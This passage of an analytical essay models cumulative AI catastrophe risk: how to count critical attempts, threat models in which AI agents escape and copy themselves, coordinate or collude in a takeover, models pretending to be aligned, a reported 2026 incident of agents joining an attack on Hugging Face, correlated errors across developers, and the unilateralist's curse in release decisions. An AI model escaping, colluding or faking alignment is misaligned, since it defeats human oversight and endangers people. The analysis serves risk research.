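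Counting *instances* makes sense if each conversation or task is a separate chance for something to go wrong, such as a user persuading one copy to help with an attack. It makes less sense for a flaw in the model itself, because all the copies share it.

Even when each instance might make its own bid for control, multiplying by the number of instances can badly overstate the risk. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that shuts down all its systems as soon as it catches one serious bid. Suppose each bid has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 19% chance of being noticed and stopped, and an 80% chance of failing unnoticed. Bids that fail unnoticed change nothing, so the outcome depends on the first bid that either succeeds or alerts the developer. One in twenty of those is a success:

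**chance that a bid succeeds before the developer catches one = 1% / (1% + 19%) = 5%**

The risk can't exceed 5%, however many instances there are. Without the shutdown, a hundred such bids would carry a 63% risk. The calculation assumes the bids are independent and come one after another. Clymer and colleagues point out that a system might learn about the developer's defences from a failure that nobody noticed, and do better the next time. Many systems might also act at once, before the developer could respond to any.

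A *period of time* is the easiest unit to define because nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. The AI Futures Project's proposed monthly limit on risk uses this unit. However, a month in which a company trains a much stronger model counts the same as a month in which it changes nothing, unless someone adjusts *p*.

### Who could take over, and with whose help

For accidents with misaligned AI, what counts as one critical attempt depends on which systems could gain a decisive strategic advantage. AI agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal, might hold such an advantage in four ways.

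| Kind of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from other agents | Agents |
| Coordination | A set of agents try together, and are able to coordinate | Sets of agents that could cooperate |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short time | Short periods, across all agents |
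| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long time | Long periods, across all agents |

Counting agents requires a rule for when two systems are the same agent. A sensible rule is to treat them as one if they want the same outcomes in the world and share a lineage. A million copies of one model with a common goal would then be a single agent. So would a model and an updated version that kept its goal, or a model and a new system it trained to share that goal. Systems from different laboratories would be separate agents even if their goals were similar. Copies of one model that each cared only about their own survival would also be separate, because each would want a different outcome.

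Under this rule, the five developers in the example might produce five agents, if each developer's four models all inherit the same goal. They would produce twenty if the goal changed with every model, and twenty million if every copy acted only in its own interest. Unlike a count of instances, the rule treats a million cooperating copies as one opponent. But applying it requires knowing the systems' goals, and developers have no reliable way to find those out.

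A coordination advantage could depend on several developers' systems. If the twenty models could take over only by acting together, there would be one critical attempt, shared by all five developers. Each developer might test its own models thoroughly and find nothing capable of a takeover. Clymer and colleagues expect such collective dangers to be hard to test, because training a thousand AI systems to seize control of a mock company together would be difficult. They suggest measuring how much better AI systems do at dangerous research as their number grows from ten to a hundred to a thousand, and estimating how many illicit messages the systems could exchange unnoticed.

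With a correlation advantage, the agents don't need to communicate. One system might escape from its developer and copy itself onto servers in one country, and an unrelated system might do the same in another. If the second escape comes within days of the first, people may have to deal with both at once, whereas after six months they may already have regained control. Preventing AI systems from communicating doesn't remove this danger, but more time between escapes gives people more time to correct each one.

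In this case the number of systems can matter more than the formula for cumulative risk suggests. Suppose systems escape at random, once a year on average, and people need a month to contain each one and can always handle one escaped system but never two at the same time. The chance of an overlap within a year is about 7%. Doubling the number of systems, and so the average number of escapes, raises it to about 23%. Treating the two halves of the population as separate attempts, each with a 7% risk, would give only 13%, because it leaves out overlaps between a system from one half and a system from the other. The risk also depends heavily on how long containment takes. With one escape a year and six months to contain each system, the chance of an overlap is about 22%.

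In practice, each takeover attempt would have some probability of success, and that probability might rise gradually from one model to the next. All four definitions make it sound as if a system either could take over or couldn't. Suppose five successive models each have a 10% chance of trying to take over.

| Model | Chance that a takeover succeeds if the model tries | Per-attempt risk (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
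| First | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Second | 1% | 0.1% |
| Third | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fourth | 20% | 2% |
| Fifth | 60% | 6% |

The cumulative risk is 8.4%, most of it from the last two models. Critical attempts don't begin at a sharp point. Two people who agree on every number in the table might still disagree about which model is the first critical attempt. One might choose the third because it has a realistic chance of success, and the other might choose the fifth because it would probably succeed. For estimating the total risk, it is better to include all five models with their different values of *p* than to argue about which attempt is the first critical one.

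### One-off transitions and lasting conditions

According to the reference entry *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risks and step risks in his book *Superintelligence*. A *step risk* comes from a transition to a new state and doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. A *state risk* comes from remaining in a condition, so it grows the longer the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. The entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

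*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates the difference with a patient who has severe heart disease. An operation carries a high risk of death on one day, while leaving the disease untreated carries a small daily risk that adds up over months. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to the operation, and life without it, with its diseases and other hazards, to the untreated illness.

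The unit for counting a step risk is the transition, so taking longer over one doesn't add attempts, and it may lower the risk if people use the time well. A state risk accumulates over time, and the number of developers matters only if it changes the hazard or how long the dangerous condition lasts. Delaying a transition can also prolong exposure to a state risk. If the world faces a background risk of 0.2% a year, ten years of waiting for safer AI adds up to a risk of about 2%, so the delay improves the odds of survival only if it lowers the step risk by more than about two percentage points.

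AI could also create a state risk of its own, because the danger Gan attributes to models already in use grows with time. Suppose launching a powerful system carries a 3% risk, and keeping it in use carries a further 0.1% a month. The total risk is 8.7% over five years and 14% over ten. Counting only the launch would give 3% in both cases.

The monthly risk might not stay constant. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a background extinction risk that builds up as AI makes the economy grow. In one version, the hazard rises by the same amount each year while consumption grows exponentially. If the hazard started at zero and rose by 0.1 percentage points a year, the cumulative risk would be about 5% after ten years and 18% after twenty, so doubling the time would nearly quadruple the risk. In another version, the hazard levels off, after which the cumulative hazard grows by the same amount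 each year.

There may also be more than one transition to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, discusses the possibility that people will build brain emulations, which are detailed computer simulations of human brains, before other kinds of superintelligence. This might make the first transition safer, but a second transition to AI could follow. If going straight to AI carried a 10% risk, two transitions at 4% each would be slightly safer, with a total risk of 7.8%. Two transitions at 6% each would be more dangerous, with a total risk of 11.6%.

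Bostrom accepts that superintelligence may have no single launch, only a series of advances that people gradually put to use across the economy. He models a single launch for simplicity and expects his main points to carry over. This may well be right for decisions about whether to hurry or wait. But the simplification matters more for counting attempts, because a gradual process has no natural value of *n*. A hazard that changes over time describes such a process better than a number of separate attempts.

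### Attempts that no single developer makes

The critical attempts described so far each begin with someone building or releasing a dangerous system. Critch and Krueger (2020) use a broader definition in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people couldn't stop or reverse. They count deploying such a technology as one kind of event, whether it was prepotent at release or became so later.

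A system might become prepotent because of what it learns in use. It might also become uncontrollable without changing, if a war left humanity too weak to contain it. Counting new releases would miss both cases, because the release may have been harmless and the critical attempt may have begun months later without anyone deciding to make it.

Critch and Krueger also describe a case in which two groups create the danger between them. Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning development online. The system lacks an important cognitive ability, so it isn't prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that anyone can use. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system by itself, and nobody made a coordinated effort to align the result. Some members of each group might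 have seen the danger and continued developing their own products anyway, much as countries keep emitting carbon for their own economic reasons.

Technologies that are dangerous only in combination are a serious problem for any method that assigns a risk to each developer and multiplies. Two groups might each correctly report that their own technology couldn't cause a catastrophe, because the danger depends on which technologies are available at the same time. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and forty form 780. Nearly all of those pairs may be harmless, but the number of combinations that someone would have to check grows much faster than the number of models.

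The danger could also come from a whole economy. In another of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, companies run entirely by AI take over finance and manufacturing, then mining and other sources of raw materials. If these companies could eventually supply one another without human workers or customers, people would lose their economic influence over them. The companies might then use up resources or produce waste until humans could no longer survive, even though no single person or organisation had created the whole system.

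*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) makes a related argument that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it but have complementary skills, much as a corporation can do things that none of its employees could do alone. The agents might belong to one automated firm, or trade in a market where prices coordinate their work. If so, a rule that applied only to developers of AGI might cover none of the companies involved. Critch and Krueger recommend assessing whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could be combined into something dangerous, which means looking beyond what each developer has built.

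## Whether the attempts fail independently

Two laboratories with different owners, staff and computers can still make the same mistake. The formula for cumulative risk leaves this out because it assumes that attempts are independent. A *common cause* is a shared flaw or condition that makes several attempts fail together, and AI developers could share many of them. Whether common causes make the world safer or more dangerous depends partly on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe.

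### What AI developers share

Most leading language models use the same *architecture*, or arrangement of calculations, known as the transformer. Developers also train them on much of the same text, because they collect it from the same internet. If training on that text produces a harmful habit, many models may have it.

Alignment methods overlap too. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs like those they prefer. If raters reward answers that only look right, every developer that relies on their ratings has the same problem. Researchers who change jobs take their methods and assumptions with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. A developer may also train its model to imitate the outputs of a rival's model (*distillation*) and so copy that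 model's mistakes along with its skills.

Instances of one model have the most in common, because their weights are identical. They can still behave differently, since they work on different tasks and their outputs are usually partly random. They may also influence one another, as OpenAI's agents may have done in July 2026, when about 700 of 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents running the same model failed on the same mission. One agent failed on 39.4% of missions and the other on 37.2%. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. One agent handed its work to the other, so some failures may have spread from the first to the second. But failures also coincided when the agents worked side by side. Even in the least correlated arrangement, which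 paired models from two vendors, an agent's odds of failing were about 18 times higher if the other agent failed.

### Twenty attempts and one shared flaw

Suppose developers make twenty attempts with an average failure risk of 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Now suppose that all twenty rely on the same alignment method, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the method is flawed, each attempt has a 50% chance of failing; otherwise, none fail. Each attempt's risk of failure is still 5% (half of 10%), but the chance of at least one failure is now only about 10%.

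The result reverses if a catastrophe requires many failures.

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Risk if attempts are independent | Risk with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 64% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7.5% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.26% | 9.9% |
| At least 10 | about 1 in 90 million | 5.9% |

The expected number of failures is one in both cases. If failures are independent, there is often one and almost never ten. With the shared flaw, there are usually none, but if any occur, about ten do. In this example, correlation lowers the risk if one or two failures are enough and raises it if three or more must coincide.

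The first row applies if a single escaped system could disempower humanity. The last row is closer to a takeover that requires many systems to act together, or many separate escapes within a short time. The last row also matters for plans to have rival AI systems keep one another in check, because a common cause could make the monitoring systems dangerous at the same time as the system they monitor.

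In practice, some of the risk is probably shared and some isn't. Suppose the method has a 5% chance of being flawed, and each attempt also has a 2.5% chance of failing for its own reasons. The average risk is still close to 5%, but the chance of at least one failure is 43%, and the chance of at least ten is about 3%. Much of the danger from isolated accidents remains, along with about half of the danger from mass failure.

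All these comparisons hold the average risk at 5%. If developers adopt a common method that is worse than the ones they would have chosen separately, they raise both the average risk and the correlation, and the total risk may go up even when one failure is enough.

### Programs written separately

Engineers had to consider common causes of failure long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should rarely be wrong.

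Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs, each written by a student at one of two American universities. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

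Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. The common faults that the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities, so they weren't the result of one university's teaching.

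Some of the students made the same geometry mistake by forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is zero, as well as when it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places without copying. This possibility is worrying for AI alignment, because if a problem is too hard for one careful laboratory, the rest may fail for the same reason.

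The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the work, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI systems as the programmers. It used the same specification and 48 programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. More than one program failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that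 contains them.

Diversity still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed most of the errors peculiar to one program, but it couldn't remove errors that two of the three shared.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

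Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. Yet a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An outsider counting companies would have treated the two models as separate attempts.

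Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, so a company reusing its own work couldn't explain the result, though imitation between companies still could.

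If the trend continues, the most dangerous systems will also be the most alike, though evidence from computer code suggests the opposite. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve models and found that the stronger ones failed in more distinctive ways. The models' failures were still far from independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when one model wrote all five. Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest a program had to accept. That is a bad sign for catastrophic risk, which is likely to come from situations that developers didn't test.

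*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports data that closely resemble the example of the shared flaw. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong about a third of the time, measured against the majority view of 100 people. The table shows the results for 1,000 pairs of sentences.

| Outcome | Expected if independent | Observed |
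|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | about 29 pairs | 290 pairs |
| At least one model wrong | about 971 pairs | 710 pairs |
| All nine models wrong | fewer than 1 pair | 51 pairs |

Correlation would have reduced the number of disasters by about a quarter if one error were enough to cause a disaster, but would have raised it from almost none to 51 if all nine models had to be wrong.

Kohli also calculates how many independent votes the panel is equivalent to. If *k* models have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the effective number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*). With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The effective number describes how much one learns from averaging votes, so it does not work as *n* in the formula for cumulative risk. If it were used that way here,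 the formula would predict that at least one model is wrong on 58% of the pairs, when the true figure was 71%.

The correlation between models' errors varies a great deal with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of only 0.24 among models that judged other models' answers. Two of these judges differed only in the random numbers used in training, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Retraining the same model with the same method therefore produced errors that were more similar than those of different models, but not identical.

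Several models can also make the same mistake while others answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But all fifteen were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models are likely to fail together. They measured how well a file-compression program could compress pairs of 38 models' answers to open-ended questions, which shows how many patterns the two models' answers share. They then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The overlap in errors averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and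 0.09 for the least similar. Developers or regulators could use this kind of test to choose more varied systems, although even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

These studies make independence a poor default assumption, but they measure ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a legal question, rather than attempts to deceive. Misaligned goals might be more similar across developers than these mistakes are if the goals come from a training method that everyone uses, or less similar if they depend on small details of each training run.

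### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider the shared methods themselves. Many developers hope to make AI safe with several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another will work. If ten protections each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one protection.

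Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. One is RLHF, another replaces the human raters with an AI system, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They share five weaknesses:

- AI may become far more capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
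- A model may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging whether a task was done well may be nearly as hard as doing it.
- A model may behave well in training and apply what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

Six of the seven techniques have the last of these weaknesses. The exception is *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it. They see more immediate promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is pretending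 to be aligned. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and doesn't depend on anyone judging the model's answers.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They don't estimate how likely each condition is, and two techniques with the same weakness don't have to fail at the same moment. They also leave out other protections, such as monitoring a model after release. Still, they show that correlation can raise the cumulative risk even when one failure is enough.

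Suppose each of twenty developers uses three protections, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a catastrophe follows if all three fail at any one developer. If all the failures are independent, the risk is 0.1% per developer and about 2% across all twenty. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a single flaw that defeats all three protections at every developer. The cumulative risk is then 10%. Making the developers fail together would by itself lower the cumulative risk, but the shared flaw also raises each developer's own risk a hundredfold.

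### What a run of successes shows

Suppose twenty attempts have gone well. If they were independent and each was known to carry a 5% risk, the next attempt would still carry a 5% risk.

If the risk is unknown, a record of safe attempts helps, but not much. Even if every attempt carried a 14% risk, twenty in a row would be safe about 5% of the time. Ruling out risks above one in ten thousand with the same confidence would take about 30,000 safe attempts. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish extremely low failure rates, and that experiments can't show that separate versions of software fail independently at such rates. The record is even less useful if each developer has its own level of risk, because one developer's caution is little evidence of another's.

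A shared method makes successes much more informative. In the earlier example, the method had a 10% chance of being flawed, and a flawed method failed half the time. The table shows how the estimates change as attempts succeed.

| Safe attempts so far | Chance that the method is flawed | Risk of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| 20 | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 20 million |

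In this example only a flawed method can fail, so a failure would show that the method is flawed. If the first attempt failed and people caught it in time, the risk that the next attempt with the same method would fail would rise from 5% to 50%.

This reassuring table depends on the assumption that a flawed method fails half the time from the start. A method may instead work up to some level of capability and then fail. RLHF could fail this way, because people can't reliably rate work they no longer understand. If there is a 10% chance that the method breaks down above a level nobody has reached, twenty or even a thousand safe attempts below that level would leave the chance at 10%. Every developer that passed that level with the same method would be in danger, and if followers are only months behind the leader, several might pass it before anyone noticed the flaw.

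## Why well-meaning developers in large numbers proceed too often

If several developers could make the same critical attempt and each judges alone whether it is wise, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the result the *unilateralist's curse*. A group whose members can each act alone will take a harmful action too often, even if every member cares only about the common good.

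One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, and only one of them had to misjudge the risk for it to happen. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits, reportedly expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the highest estimate decides

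Suppose *N* developers are considering the same action, which has a true value *V* to the world. *V* is negative if the action does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*, so each developer makes an estimate equal to *V* plus an independent random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Each developer acts if its own estimate is positive.

When *V* is negative, a developer goes ahead by mistake only if its error is larger than −*V*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. Each developer then holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), so its chance of going ahead by mistake is 1 − *F*(−*V*). Putting this in place of *p* in the formula for cumulative risk gives:

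**chance that at least one developer goes ahead = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ**

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an action has a true value of −1 and developers' errors in estimating it follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve on which about two-thirds of errors fall between −1 and 1). *F*(1) is 0.841, so each developer wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The table adds two worse actions for comparison.

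| Developers | Someone acts, if *V* = −1 | Someone acts, if *V* = −2 | Someone acts, if *V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |

Nobody in this example is selfish, and the estimates are right on average. A larger group's average is more accurate, but its highest estimate tends to be further above the true value. With twenty developers and a true value of −1, the highest estimate is typically about +0.9. The same problem in auctions is called the *winner's curse*. The bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

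The curse is weak when an action is obviously terrible, as the last column shows. Its strength depends on how bad the action is compared with how widely the estimates vary. If the errors were twice as large, an action worth −2 would go ahead as often as one worth −1 does in the table. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI range from almost nothing to near-certainty, so the errors are probably large.

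### Remedies, and which ones AI developers could use

The next table compares ways for five developers to decide, under the same assumptions about errors.

| Rule | Harmful action (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Good action (*V* = 1) doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer can go ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |
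| Any developer can block | 0.01% | 58% |

Acting on the average works best because the errors partly cancel out, but it requires developers to share what they know. Rival AI companies already share some of it. Anthropic, for example, published many detailed safety evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But companies guard their training methods, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that spreading the information may itself be the dangerous act. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

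A developer can instead raise its own threshold for acting. Its decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, and in that case everyone else has probably judged the action harmful. It should therefore assume that its own estimate is the highest when it judges what the action is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best shared threshold when the true values of possible actions also follow a standard normal distribution. With two developers, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

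For four developers and an action worth −1, this higher threshold cuts the chance that someone acts from 50% to 9%. However, all four also hold back from an action worth +1 about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen otherwise. This remedy is the easiest for an AI company to adopt because it requires neither permission nor confidential information from rivals. But if only one of the four raises its threshold, the chance that someone acts falls only from 50% to 42%.

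*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines the reasoning behind such caution, using a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. Suppose fifteen researchers could each publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each has a private hint that is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable hint published, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. A rational researcher would infer from the silence of the other fourteen that they all had unfavourable hints, and would stay silent too. But if everyone always stays silent, their silence is not evidence of unfavourable hints, and the researcher should follow their own hint again.

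Researchers can avoid near-certain failure from the curse if each one with a favourable hint publishes only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, and adding more researchers hardly changes this. A majority vote would still do much better, letting the harmful paper through less than 2% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make such calculations in practice. The post replies that firms bidding in US federal auctions have avoided the winner's curse impressively well.

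AI developers have no established way to hold a binding vote on a risky project. A developer could still imagine the vote and go ahead only if it expected most of the others to agree, which Bostrom and colleagues suggest for groups that can't communicate. The vote might not favour restraint, though. The open letter from Microsoft, for example, calls for open-weight AI to spread into every sector. People who thought the technology too dangerous may also never have learned to build it, so a vote among developers would leave them out.

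The last remedy is to defer to an institution, such as a law or a professional body. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they waited until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. AI developers have less to defer to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

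Some developers may welcome more rules. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi quotes an account of a visit to Congress in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was open to mandatory testing before release and thought independent federal audits made a lot of sense. A national rule could stop a country's most optimistic company from deciding for the rest. But Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem then arises between countries, because the most optimistic government may allow what the others forbid.

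### One decision: whether to release or train a dangerous model

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Suppose five developers each had such a model, and releasing it would be harmful. If four held back but the fifth released its model because it thought the benefits outweighed the dangers, the public would still get a harmful model.

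Some of the people Mills spoke to want companies to stop training new models. Training a model is a separate decision from releasing it, and the curse applies to both. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If a model could escape during testing, the most optimistic developer able to train one might cause harm even if nobody released it.

In spring 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was so capable, and used it for defensive work. The UK's AI Security Institute then found similar cyberattack ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Schneier (2026) noted in May, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, that anyone could use the OpenAI model. Anthropic's restraint had kept that level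 of ability from the public for only a few weeks.

This resembles the curse but isn't strong evidence for it. The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's release was a mistake, and OpenAI may have relied on different safeguards rather than a more optimistic estimate. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic itself released a version for general use about two months after the preview, with unusual limits on what users could do.

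The curse model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. But if one developer has much better safeguards than another, the first may be right to release its model and the second right to withhold its own. The curse model also allows only two choices, releasing or not releasing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, adds a *pre-release*, in which defenders get a model first while attackers remain one generation behind. In its analysis, the effect of a release depends on how much better the new model is than the last one, rather than on how capable it is in absolute terms. But a pre-release protects people only until a rival releases a comparable model, so the most optimistic rival may still determine how long that protection lasts.

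The model also treats an action as happening once, whether one developer takes it or five do, but each critical attempt can add its own danger. If five developers each have a 16% chance of going ahead, and each attempt independently carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 8%. If all five are certain to go ahead, it is 41%. The curse helps to explain how many attempts people make, but the total danger also depends on the risk of each attempt.

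### Profit and shared mistakes

Real developers also act for private gain. Employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profit over safety. Suppose each of five developers expects a private gain worth 0.5 on the same scale, and goes ahead if its estimate of the action's value plus this gain is positive. For an action worth −1, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%. Competition can increase this private gain, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

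Profit also limits what the remedies can do. If the action were worth −0.4, all five developers would go ahead even if they knew its value exactly. Sharing information would not stop them, because it only corrects mistakes and they would not be making one. They would need a reason to give up the gain, such as a law with penalties.

Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make its best remedies less effective. If all five developers made exactly the same error, they would all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance of a harmful action would be 16%, the same as with one developer. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be about 41%. At that correlation, a majority vote would approve the harmful action about 11% of the time, compared with 3.1% if the errors were independent.

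Adding voters reduces errors only up to a point. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates this limit for AI agents that are each right 80% of the time. With error correlations like those measured between open-weight models from different families, a majority vote among even an unlimited number of agents would still have between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate. Developers who read the same research and use similar tests might have a similar problem, though nobody has measured the correlation between their release decisions.

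### Whether history favours mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice. Many advances people now value came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) call it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

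"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several possible explanations for why acting alone seems to have worked out well in the past. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm. Earlier societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness. Or humanity may have been lucky. Many separate inventions might amount to one large bet on science, which could have been unwise even if it succeeded.

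Hornbein (2020) argues in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most fields, because finding a better way to do anything is hard and the pressure to conform is still strong. Dissenters face lawsuits, lost promotions and the disapproval of friends. Where special caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, he thinks that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor.

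This is a good objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is weaker for frontier AI. A developer who goes ahead may gain money and prestige, so the usual pressures against bold action may not apply. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. One reader replied to *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that the curse may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technologies can have irreversible effects. We can't use the historical record to rule this out, since nobody would have survived to record an action that killed everyone.

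Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should usually pass it on to later trials, which exist to catch the dangers. Markets also benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless.

Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. Rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theories, and their estimates differ more. His drug example also suggests asking whether anyone can correct a developer's mistake after the decision. Testing before release may catch a mistaken decision to train a model, provided the model can't escape first, but once a developer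 publishes a model's weights, no one can take them back.

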